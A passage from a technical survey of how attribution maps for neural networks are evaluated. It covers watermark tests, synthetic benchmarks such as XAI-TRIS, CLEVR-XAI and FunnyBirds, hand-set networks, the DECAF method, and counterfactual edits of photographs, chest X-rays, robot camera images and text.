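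A more direct test would erase the lettering from the background and leave it on the animal. If a balanced network then performed worse, it had probably been using the background lettering to interpret the covered fur. The test would need a control edit of similar size, because a half-erased watermark is itself unlike the training images.

The 2% to 3% figure pools watermarked and unwatermarked images, and the unwatermarked ones score close to 1 after either kind of training. A paired test more relevantly compares how much credit the watermark gains in each kind of network. For dogs, the gain was larger in class-linked networks than in balanced ones, by 15% with integrated gradients and 43% with LRP-αβ. So training did affect the maps, but most of the gain also appeared in balanced networks, and someone with only one network couldn't tell how much of it came from class-linked training.

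Other experiments suggest that both the image and the model affect the maps. Zhou and colleagues found that the credit SHAP gave a watermark depended on how much the network needed it and how large its lettering was. In BAM, Grad-CAM distinguished networks that used a pasted dog from networks that didn't. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or the plain gradient, and they used only one type of convolutional network, so their result may not apply to all maps.

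In Lapuschkin and colleagues' work on video games, the maps also changed when the image didn't. They trained networks to play Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and saved each network 200 times during training. They then made LRP maps of the same game frames for every saved version and computed the same kind of score as for the watermark. The ball gained importance first, then the paddle, and after about 50 rounds of training, the tunnels at the side of the wall, which let the ball bounce behind the bricks and score repeatedly.

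Clark and colleagues point out that objects in such games stand out against plain backgrounds. That could explain why the ball gets a lot of credit, but not why its credit changes on identical frames, so the changes must come from the networks. But Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't edit the ball or the tunnels to measure how much each network relied on them, so the maps may have changed by the wrong amount.

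Clark and colleagues have good evidence that, for the methods tested, a highlighted watermark doesn't show that a network learned to associate the watermark with a class. Their evidence is weaker for the broader claim that attributions are largely independent of the model.

### Edge detectors as rivals

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested whether attribution methods can outperform model-free maps on artificial images, in which they knew exactly which pixels carried information about the class. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris. There are four tasks:

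- Linear: a T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- Rigid: the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- XOR: both shapes are always present, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

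The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so background pixels beside a shape can act as suppressors for the noise underneath the shape. The benchmark counts attribution to these background pixels as an error.

One of its scores is the region share for the informative pixels $S$. Another measures how far the attribution would have to move to match them:

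$$\text{EMD score} = 1 - \frac{\text{OT}(a, S)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

where OT is the smallest average distance that achieves the match and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between two pixels in the image, about 89. If all the attribution is 10 pixels from where it should be, the score is still 0.89. Differences between methods can therefore look small on this scale even when a map misses a shape whose blocks are only 8 pixels wide.

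Clark, Wilming and Haufe compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that don't depend on a model: two edge detectors, random noise and the image itself. They tested the methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and analysed only images that the models classified correctly. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as one would expect if they attributed importance to suppressors. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, one of the edge detectors, did better than nearly all the attribution methods.

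The filter probably did well because a smoothed background has few sharp edges, so the edges of the shapes stand out. The shapes were also unusually conspicuous on the rigid task. The benchmark's designers had increased the shapes' contrast until the models could solve the task, so they advise caution about those results. Two methods designed with suppressors in mind, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did well on the linear task and best on XOR, but didn't generalise well to most of the other nonlinear settings.

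The benchmark also contains evidence that maps depend on the model. On the rigid task with smoothed backgrounds, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional one 100%, but their maps scored very differently. Salience can't explain that difference, since both networks received the same images. But the benchmark can't distinguish an unfaithful map from one that correctly shows a network using suppressors, since either could score low. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) continues this testing with XAI-TRIS and brain scans that contain artificial lesions.

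In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. They compared 15 attribution maps with an edge map, a blob in the centre of the image and random noise, using 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one part. The edge map's highest-scoring point fell inside the changed part 65% of the time, more often than for any attribution method that gave a usable map for every photograph. The centre blob overlapped the changed part about as well as the best attribution map. Edge detectors are less competitive when the test measures effects on the output.

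But blurring the areas marked by the edge map or the blob didn't lower the detector's score significantly more than blurring random areas did, whereas blurring the areas marked by 12 of the 15 other maps did. No map beat random noise on an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Kuturin and colleagues used only blur for the main comparison, and on the earlier detector some advantages changed sign when they filled the removed areas with an average colour instead.

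## Experiments with rendered scenes and constructed models

A computer can render an image from a written description of the scene's objects, colours, lights and camera. An experimenter can change one factor, such as a wall's colour from blue to red, by editing one entry and rendering the scene again. The rest of the description stays the same. If the experimenter removes a dog, the new image shows what was behind it instead of a dog-shaped hole.

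Editing an object can still change pixels outside it. A larger ball casts a larger shadow and hides more of the wall, so the scored region should include those pixels. Rendering also doesn't reveal which factors a network uses. To address this, some of the experiments below choose a task that seems to require the network to use a particular factor, some measure the effect of each edit, and one sets the network's weights by hand.

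### Questions about one object among many

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, keep the picture fixed and change the question. Their network takes a picture of three to ten geometric objects and answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" An attribution map for that answer should highlight the sphere, and a question about another object should shift the attribution to that object. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions that involve comparing or counting objects.

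One score, mass accuracy, is the region share for the object in question. The other, rank accuracy, takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object's region $R$:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top}_K \cap R|}{K}$$

The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. On those answers, the average scores were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects |
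|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Object size partly explains Grad-CAM's poor result, since its rank accuracy more than triples on large objects. Grad-CAM also gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, so it can't highlight one place over another when the same channel is equally active in both. This limitation matters more in these scenes than in a photograph of one animal.

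These are the best scores each method could get, because Arras and colleagues chose its settings by comparing the maps with the correct regions. Someone without those regions couldn't have tuned the methods this way. Integrated gradients did best with the average colour as its reference, a grey close to the background. With a black reference, its mass accuracy would have been 0.27. The grey reference also guarantees that the background gets little credit, whatever the network does.

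The ranking contradicts the weight-randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the prediction being explained. Their results do show that guided backpropagation did more than copy the picture. It gave 72% of its credit to objects, including 58% to the object in question, which a copy of the picture would not favour.

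The best version of LRP used a rule that keeps only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues proved that this kind of rule converges to nearly the same map for every class, but Arras and colleagues saw no sign that this harmed the maps of their 12-layer network. The two results are compatible because Sixt and colleagues changed the class while the network's activations stayed the same. In Arras and colleagues' experiment, a new question changes the activations in the upper layers, and LRP uses those activations to distribute credit.

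The benchmark assumes that the network relies mainly on the object in question. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and the scores hardly changed. But this check uses the same maps that the benchmark is meant to test. Recolouring each object in turn and recording the network's answers would test the assumption directly. The benchmark's regions also leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise shapes.

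### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measure the effect of each edit. They render 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and can remove any part. They remove a random number of parts from half of the training pictures, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training labels give those species equal probability.

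The correctness score tests whether a map ranks the five parts in the order of their measured effects. For each of $N$ birds, let $\rho_n$ be the rank correlation between the attribution on each part and the drop in the class's raw score when that part is removed. Then

$$\text{correctness} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation. Converted back to ordinary rank correlations, the results were:

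| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The best of these four methods differs for each network. Grad-CAM, which came last on the questions about shapes, ranks first on VGG16. Hesse and colleagues found that all the methods they examined were weak on correctness, and suggest that a map may be too simple to describe the network. Their reference is also simplified, because removing parts one at a time ignores interactions between them.

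The framework's other two scores are completeness and contrastivity. Completeness combines several checks, including whether the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain and whether it changes when they are removed. Contrastivity compares the maps for two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. Each map should favour the parts that its species shares with the bird. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on contrastivity with VGG16 but only 0.48, about chance level, with the transformer.

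Hesse and colleagues average the three scores but doubt that a single number is enough to compare methods. For example, LIME's maps only mark regions as important or not, so correctness and contrastivity can't be computed and count as zero in the average. This lowers LIME's overall score to about 0.3, although its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest overall score, 0.90. A map can describe such a network unusually well, so the score depends on the network as well as the explanation.

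### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designing the data isn't enough, because equally accurate networks can use different evidence. They trained a network on two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. It also did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than chance when shown only the central ones.

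They therefore set the weights themselves. One of their networks counts the pixels of several chosen colours and predicts the most common. To build a colour detector, they first test whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

This gives 1 if $x > i$ and 0 otherwise. The network can then recognise exactly the number $N$ with

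$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N = 5$, an input of 5 gives $1 - 0 = 1$ and an input of 6 gives $1 - 1 = 0$. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a colour:

$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Later layers add up the detections. Every pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability by the same amount, every pixel of a rival colour lowers it, and background pixels have no effect. The correct map therefore assigns these pixels +1, −1 and 0, respectively.

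Zhang and colleagues scored maps by their precision (how much of the credit falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area gets credit). A method passed if the harmonic mean of the two was at least 0.5. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black reference (0, 0, 0) but passed with the true background colour (20, 20, 20), a difference people can barely see. DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed when only the winning colour counted, and LIME passed or failed depending on how an algorithm divided the picture into patches.

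A failure shows that a method isn't faithful for every network, and Zhang and colleagues claim no more than that. It may be weak evidence about trained networks, since few of them would respond to the colour (255, 127, 0) and ignore (254, 127, 0). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

Because they knew the correct map, they could also check how accurately removal tests rank attribution methods. They gave the network unpredictable responses to colours outside its list, as a trained network might have, and ranked eight methods by deletion and insertion with a black fill. The correlation with the ranking by the correct map was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without the unpredictable responses, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.61. In a simpler setting, where the background was black, adapted versions of the two tests reached 0.94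 and 0.98. These results are unusually direct evidence that an unfamiliar fill can make a removal test unreliable.

### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) also use known answers to compare scores. CAM stands for class activation map, a family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. The researchers place filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from *Where's Waldo?* All six classes share the same backgrounds, so a network can't use the background to identify the class. The four networks they trained were about 99% accurate.

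For ten attribution methods, they measured how closely each map matched the shape, and then which scores that need no correct map agreed best with this measurement. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence falls when only the marked regions remain visible, agreed least. It also gives a perfect result to a map that marks everything. Their own score, ARCC, agreed best:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

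Coherency is the correlation between a map and a second map computed from the image after masking it with the first. Complexity is how much of the image the map marks, and ROAD is the removal test that fills in removed pixels by interpolation. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so it stayed at 0.71 when Domeniconi and colleagues flattened one map by raising its values to the power ⅛, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

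ARCC may have had an advantage, because many of the shapes were small and its complexity term gives higher scores to small marked areas. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. The target also gives equal credit to every pixel of a shape, although a network could recognise a square by its corners. The hand-set weights avoid this problem.

Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM, which sharpens a map by multiplying it by maps from deeper layers. RefineCAM raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on one network but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on another. Multiplication tends to shrink the marked area, so some of the gains may come from ARCC's complexity term.

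### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

The tests above mostly ask where a map puts its credit. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, studies the response that the map is supposed to describe. DECAF takes a counterfactual pair and reveals both images step by step from the same uninformative starting point, such as a blurred average of the two. At each stage $t$, it records the difference between the outputs:

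$$r_t = f(x^1_t) - f(x^0_t)$$

At the last stage both images are complete, so $r_t$ equals the factor effect $\Delta f$. A threshold $\varepsilon$ determines whether this effect is large enough to matter. Let $a = 1$ if $|\Delta f| \ge \varepsilon$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, and let $s$ be the sign of $\Delta f$. DECAF then sorts each response into one of three categories:

$$E_t = a\max(s\,r_t, 0), \qquad C_t = a\max(-s\,r_t, 0), \qquad F_t = (1 - a)\,|r_t|$$

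Evidence $E$ is any response in the same direction as the final effect, and contradiction $C$ is any response in the opposite direction. Fragility $F$ is any response along the way when the final effect is negligible. The three always add up to $|r_t|$, and DECAF averages each over the stages and the pairs.

Suppose we reveal three watermark pairs in three equally weighted steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$:

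| Pair | First response | Second response | Final effect | $E$ | $C$ | $F$ | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the first pair, $E = (0 + 0.20 + 0.30)/3 = 0.17$ and $C = 0.10/3 = 0.03$. The average response is the same size for all three pairs, but the watermark ends up raising the output substantially in the first, less in the second and hardly at all in the third.

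The result depends on the threshold. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the final effect in the third pair would count, and its fragility of 0.20 would split into evidence of 0.103 and contradiction of 0.097. The result also depends on the path used to reveal the images, since another path would give different intermediate responses. Only the factor effect is independent of both choices.

DECAF uses such a pair to classify the response to a factor, not to make a pixel map. The classification gives a reference for judging maps. For example, a map shouldn't give the factor net credit on pairs with high fragility, but methods that run the network on partly hidden images, such as RISE, may still give it some.

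### Tests of DECAF on rendered scenes

The 3D Shapes dataset has 480,000 scenes covering every combination of six factors: floor colour, wall colour, and the object's colour, size, shape and orientation. Each scene can therefore be compared with another that differs only in the chosen factor. Lei You trained 30 networks on five tasks and measured their responses to all six factors. In one shape classifier, the object's shape and the floor colour produced almost the same average response, but the response to shape was mainly evidence, while the response to floor colour was fragility.

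The experiments used separate networks to test each category against behaviour. For the evidence category, networks were trained to recognise shapes in scenes where wall colour agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time. Shortcut vulnerability was the fall in accuracy when that agreement dropped from 95% to 5%. Over 52 checkpoints from eight training runs, vulnerability correlated at 0.936 with the evidence margin, which is the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so this result is weaker support than the same correlation over 52 separate networks would be.

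The test of contradiction used another 30 networks, trained on tasks in which changing the wall context preserved, removed or reversed the effect of the object's colour. Contradiction had a correlation of 0.961 with how often the predicted labels swapped, while the average size of the response had a correlation of −0.036. This difference isn't surprising, because a reversed effect can be as large as a preserved one. The intermediate images were all complete scenes, some with the other wall context, so none was off-distribution.

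In another experiment, on tabular data, training examples designed to reverse an effect usually did so in random forests and small neural networks. In three other kinds of model, the effect almost always disappeared instead of reversing.

### The ImageNet-9 audit

ImageNet-9 contains photographs in nine classes, with versions that keep the foreground object and replace the background. Lei You audited 72 networks on it: 24 existing ImageNet classifiers and 48 trained on versions with different backgrounds. The audit compared DECAF's categories with three behaviours:

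- A new background changes the prediction or lowers the correct class's probability by at least 0.20.
- The prediction switches to the class that the new background suggests.
- Changing the background has almost no effect, but blur, noise or a similar disturbance has a large one.

The main test used 32 networks and 8,289 pairs of cases whose average responses differed in size by at most 5%. The largest of $E$, $C$ and $F$ matched an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for size alone.

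That gap overstates DECAF's advantage. A single number can't identify one of three categories, so 35.0% is close to chance. Some of the agreement is also built in, because the third behaviour requires a final effect below 0.02, the same threshold used to assign responses to fragility. In a fairer comparison, classifiers were trained to predict the behaviours and tested on new families of networks. Classifiers using DECAF's numbers reached an average AUROC of 0.862, and those using simpler statistics of the same responses, such as how often the sign changed, reached 0.867.

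The factor effect alone detected reliance on the background better than evidence did, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.930. This is expected, because such reliance is itself a change between complete images. The fragility results are harder to interpret. When a pair's final effect is negligible, fragility equals the size of the response by definition, so the two scores should rank such pairs identically. But the reported AUROCs are 0.878 and 0.433, which is possible only if the two scores were computed on different pairs.

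The audit also tested how the results depended on the path. Revealing the images patch by patch instead of gradually sharpening them increased the total response by about 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Network rankings were much more consistent between the two paths when based on evidence (correlations of 0.77 and 0.86) than when based on total response (0.17 and 0.26). Changing the threshold to 0.01 or 0.05 moved responses between categories but didn't change these broad conclusions.

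### DECAF on FunnyBirds

DECAF can also rank the parts of one image by treating the removal of each part as a separate pair. Lei You tested such rankings on FunnyBirds by replacing parts in two ways that DECAF hadn't used. On ImageNet, the test deleted square patches in the same way as DECAF. The average rank correlations with the measured effects were:

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
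| DECAF, nine stages | 0.406 | 0.379 |
| Factor effect alone | 0.324 | 0.371 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |

The intermediate stages helped when the test used a different kind of removal, but hardly helped when it used the same kind. The gain on FunnyBirds came mostly from the vision transformer, and there was none on VGG16. DECAF also had an advantage over the map-making methods because it removed exactly the parts or patches that the test would rank.

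When the target was FunnyBirds' own rendered removals, the factor effect alone had an average correlation of 0.913, higher than any version of DECAF. So if an experimenter can make the exact edit of interest, the simplest reference is the change in the output.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

Hesse and colleagues think their findings carry over to real data, mainly because the findings agree with earlier work. They also tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, which made little difference because the networks learned to ignore them. That result doesn't cover photographs in which the background helps identify the class, since using the background can then improve a network's predictions. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well. Generative models can now make similar edits to photographs, though with less control over what else changes.

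A direct comparison suggests that rankings of attribution methods on FunnyBirds partly carry over to photographs. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) reports scores for the same methods on FunnyBirds and on a test that deletes patches from photographs. For eight of them, all versions of RISE or gradient methods, the two rankings correlate at 0.71. The weakest method was the same on both, but the plain gradient was fourth on photographs and seventh on FunnyBirds. Two versions of integrated gradients also swapped order, and they did so again in Lei You's experiments.

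*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings of attribution methods varied greatly with the dataset, the network and the test, but were very consistent between checkpoints from a single training run. A developer choosing a method would therefore learn more from testing the candidates on an earlier checkpoint of the same network than from a published ranking, whether it was based on rendered birds or on photographs.

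## Experiments that edit one factor in photographs, scans and text

Generative models can change one factor in a real photograph, scan or sentence and leave most of the rest unchanged, so experimenters can make counterfactual pairs from the kinds of input that people want explained. But a photograph comes without a scene description, so it is harder to confirm that only that factor changed.

### How an editor makes a pair

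The image editors in these experiments are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. The user supplies a picture and an instruction, such as "make the fur black". At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

$$\bar e = e(z, \varnothing) + s\,\big[e(z, c) - e(z, \varnothing)\big]$$

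Here $z$ is the partly noisy image, $c$ is the instruction and $s$ sets the strength of the edit. A second setting keeps the result close to the original picture. Some editors also accept a mask and repaint only the area inside it.

In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) describe how such edits can fail. They used an image editor to try to darken or brighten the background behind cats and dogs without changing the fur. In one picture, the animal changed but the background hardly did, and in another, both the background and the whole animal changed. They then switched to ordinary image processing, which brightened or darkened pixels towards the edges of the picture. Even this may have altered the animals, because a network trained on unbiased data began to classify some of the dogs as cats.

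They relate these failures to the theoretical result that an editor can reproduce the distribution of its training images without learning which properties cause which. If we ask for grey hair, the editor might also add wrinkles, because most grey-haired people in the training images are old. An age classifier that uses wrinkles and ignores hair would then respond to the edit. We would wrongly conclude that it relies on hair colour, and a map that correctly marked the wrinkles would fail the test.

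Penzel and Denzler recommend looking at the edited images, which would reveal the wrinkles. But repainting can also leave faint textures that only a network detects, and finding those requires a harmless edit made with the same editor.

### Changing a property in small steps

Instead of comparing two images, Penzel and Denzler raise the edit strength gradually and record the model's output for each image. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the images in order. The slope at each image comes from its neighbours,

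$$g_j = \frac{f(x_{j+1}) - f(x_{j-1})}{2}$$

or from its one neighbour at either end. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the slope:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X f|\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m |g_j|$$

A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step. With only two images, the score equals the size of the factor effect.

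The intermediate images matter when a response rises and then falls. Suppose we change a young person's hair from brown through grey to white, and a classifier's probability of "old" is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in turn. Comparing only the first and last images gives a factor effect of zero, but the score is 0.32.

Noise can also produce steep slopes, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and test whether the score for the true order is unusual. Even a tiny smooth response passes this test easily, because neighbouring images are nearly identical and usually produce nearly identical outputs, which makes the true order stand out from the shuffled versions. In their main example, background edits with scores as low as 0.00006 were statistically significant, so the size of the score is more informative than its significance.

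To test the method, they trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary pictures, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from dark dogs and light cats. Their accuracies were:

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Dark cats, light dogs | Dark dogs, light cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
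| Dark dogs, light cats | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

The biased networks relied partly on fur colour. When the colours were reversed, they were still right nearly half the time, whereas a network that used only fur colour would have been wrong almost every time.

Darkening the fur in a picture of a light-furred dog switched both biased networks' predictions but not the ordinary network's. The scores separated the networks much less clearly, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. When Penzel and Denzler averaged the outputs over ten pictures of dogs and ten of cats, the biased networks' scores were 1.4 to 1.9 times as high as the ordinary network's. The ordinary network may have used fur colour a little, or it may have responded to something else in the edit. The score also doesn't show direction, so readers need the curve of outputs to see whether darker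 fur favours "cat" or "dog".

Penzel and Denzler compared this approach with pixel maps from six methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion. The maps often highlighted the dog's head. LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs, marked the head as evidence for opposite classes in the two biased networks, and the signs flipped when the editor made the fur black. The maps therefore seem to have changed in the right place and direction, though this is one picture and the paper gives no scores for the match. The original picture alone could not show whether the head mattered for its colour, shape or ears. Penzel and Denzler conclude that edits can replace maps and can also help people interpret them.

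A skin-cancer experiment separated the networks much better. Many pictures of harmless moles in a public archive contain colourful patches, so a network may learn to associate patches with harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler pasted patches of increasing opacity into ten pictures of melanoma. A ResNet-18 trained with patches in half of the mole pictures scored 0.0053, while one trained without patches scored 0.0006. For three other architectures, the network trained with patches scored between 13 and about 500 times as high as the one trained without them. The edit leaves the surrounding skin untouched and puts the factor in a known location, so it would be a good basis for a paired test of maps.

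### Findings in chest X-rays

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used edits to select the cases on which to score maps. They took X-rays from three collections in which experts had drawn boxes around abnormal findings. Then they asked six vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, whether each X-ray showed the finding in question. The correct answer was always "yes". A case had to pass three checks:

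1. The model answers "yes" to the original X-ray.
2. An editor called RadEdit repaints the inside of the box without the finding, and the model's answer changes.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, in two versions, and the answer stays the same both times.

When the models answered directly, 1,880 of roughly 37,000 model-question combinations passed (about 5%). When they reasoned step by step first, 2,060 passed. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, answered 58% of the questions from the ImaGenome collection correctly but passed all three checks on only 20%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that many correct answers don't depend on the annotated region. In some of these cases, however, the edit may have failed and left the finding visible.

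The filter is much better than assuming that a model uses what an expert marked. It doesn't completely rule out artefacts, because the third check shows only that repainting outside the box is harmless. Repainting inside the box while keeping the finding would be a closer control. Xiong and colleagues note that a model may also use evidence outside the box.

They converted each map into boxes around its strongest areas and compared these with the experts' boxes. Overlap is the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers. Precision is the fraction of the map's boxes that lies inside the experts' boxes. For direct answers, the percentages were:

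| Method | ImaGenome: overlap / precision | VinDR-CXR: overlap / precision | PadChest-GR: overlap / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attention head | 16 / 48 | 7 / 11 | 14 / 31 |
| Attention rollout | 3 / 13 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 9 |
| LRP | 6 / 23 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 12 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39 / 39 | 8 / 8 | 23 / 23 |
| Grad-CAM | 34 / 45 | 9 / 12 | 20 / 26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 31 / 44 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 26 |
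| Integrated gradients | 12 / 46 | 9 / 15 | 13 / 34 |
| Asking the model for coordinates | 8 / 15 | 2 / 3 | 8 / 13 |
| Asking the model to name a region | 38 / 47 | 8 / 9 | 22 / 23 |
| Occlusion | 22 / 60 | 14 / 22 | 21 / 44 |
| RISE | 19 / 50 | 10 / 14 | 17 / 34 |
| MedFocus | 54 / 65 | 15 / 16 | 33 / 41 |

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, divides the chest into 11 anatomical regions, blacks out each region and some pairs of regions, and marks the region or pair whose removal most lowers the probability of the original answer. Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 existing methods reliably finds the evidence.

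The scores for gradient-weighted attention give an upper limit on chance precision. Its boxes contained nearly all of the annotated area, so its precision can't be lower than the fraction of the image that this area covers, which is the precision a random map would have. Chance is therefore at most about 39%, 8% and 23% on the three collections. Occlusion's precision was well above these limits on all three, while attention rollout, LRP and asking for coordinates fell below them on all three.

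Precision is also fairer than overlap here. If a model uses only the edge of a tumour, a correct map will cover little of the expert's box and get a low overlap score. Choosing the best threshold for each method on separate data raised the average overlap of integrated gradients from 13% to 26% and that of occlusion from 20% to 26%. But neither average is better than that of gradient-weighted attention, whose boxes are too broad to show much about where the evidence is.

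MedFocus had an advantage on ImaGenome because its list of anatomical regions came from that dataset. MedFocus selected the left lung, the right lung or both in most cases, and nearly all the ImaGenome cases involved the lungs. A map that always marked both lungs would therefore be a useful model-free control. On VinDR-CXR, MedFocus scored barely higher than occlusion on overlap and lower on precision.

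To check that blacking out a region didn't simply disrupt the models, Xiong and colleagues also blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region blacked out and 0.57 with the other box. Some of this gap is expected because MedFocus chose the region for its large effect.

All these scores come from maps of the original X-rays. The benchmark also contains an edited copy of every X-ray, with a known change in the answer, so one could compute a map for the edited copy and check whether attribution inside the box decreases. That would test factor-aligned change directly, without assuming that the model uses the whole box.

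### Irrelevant regions and robot failures

Maps based on interventions may still be useful if they warn of failures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tested this on a robot controller that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They hid random parts of the images by blurring them and measured how much the predicted movement changed. Let $h_{ki}$ be 1 if mask $k$ hides location $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the fraction hidden on average. With $N$ masks, the score for a location is

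$$S_i = \frac{1}{Nq}\sum_{k=1}^N h_{ki}\,\|\hat a_k - a\|^2$$

where $a$ is the original movement and $\hat a_k$ the movement with mask $k$. They then took the highest-scoring locations and computed the fraction that lay on walls, reflections and other things irrelevant to the task.

The study ran 41 simulated tasks with five random seeds and 25 attempts per seed. The irrelevant fraction had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the robot failed more often on tasks where its movements depended more on irrelevant regions. This was the strongest correlation among five cut-offs for "highest-scoring". The analysis pooled 18 tasks from training with 23 new ones. New tasks would be harder, so part of the correlation may reflect only whether a task was new. Calculating the correlation separately for the new tasks would show whether the maps help predict success beyond that.

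In a further experiment, similar to the size score of a paired test, Zhang and colleagues altered the irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and correlated the change in the map with the change in the movement. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their maps, depending on the kind of alteration, and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. Their method may have an advantage here because it builds its maps from changes in movement. The comparison doesn't check whether the map changed in the right place, and all the results are for one controller.

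### Fluent replacements in text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model to replace the words that an attribution method ranks highest, because deleting words or leaving mask tokens in their place creates off-distribution texts. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive. They mask the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest attributions and ask the second model to fill them in so that the review becomes negative. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to a total of 50%. An attribution method does better if the answer changes after fewer replacements.

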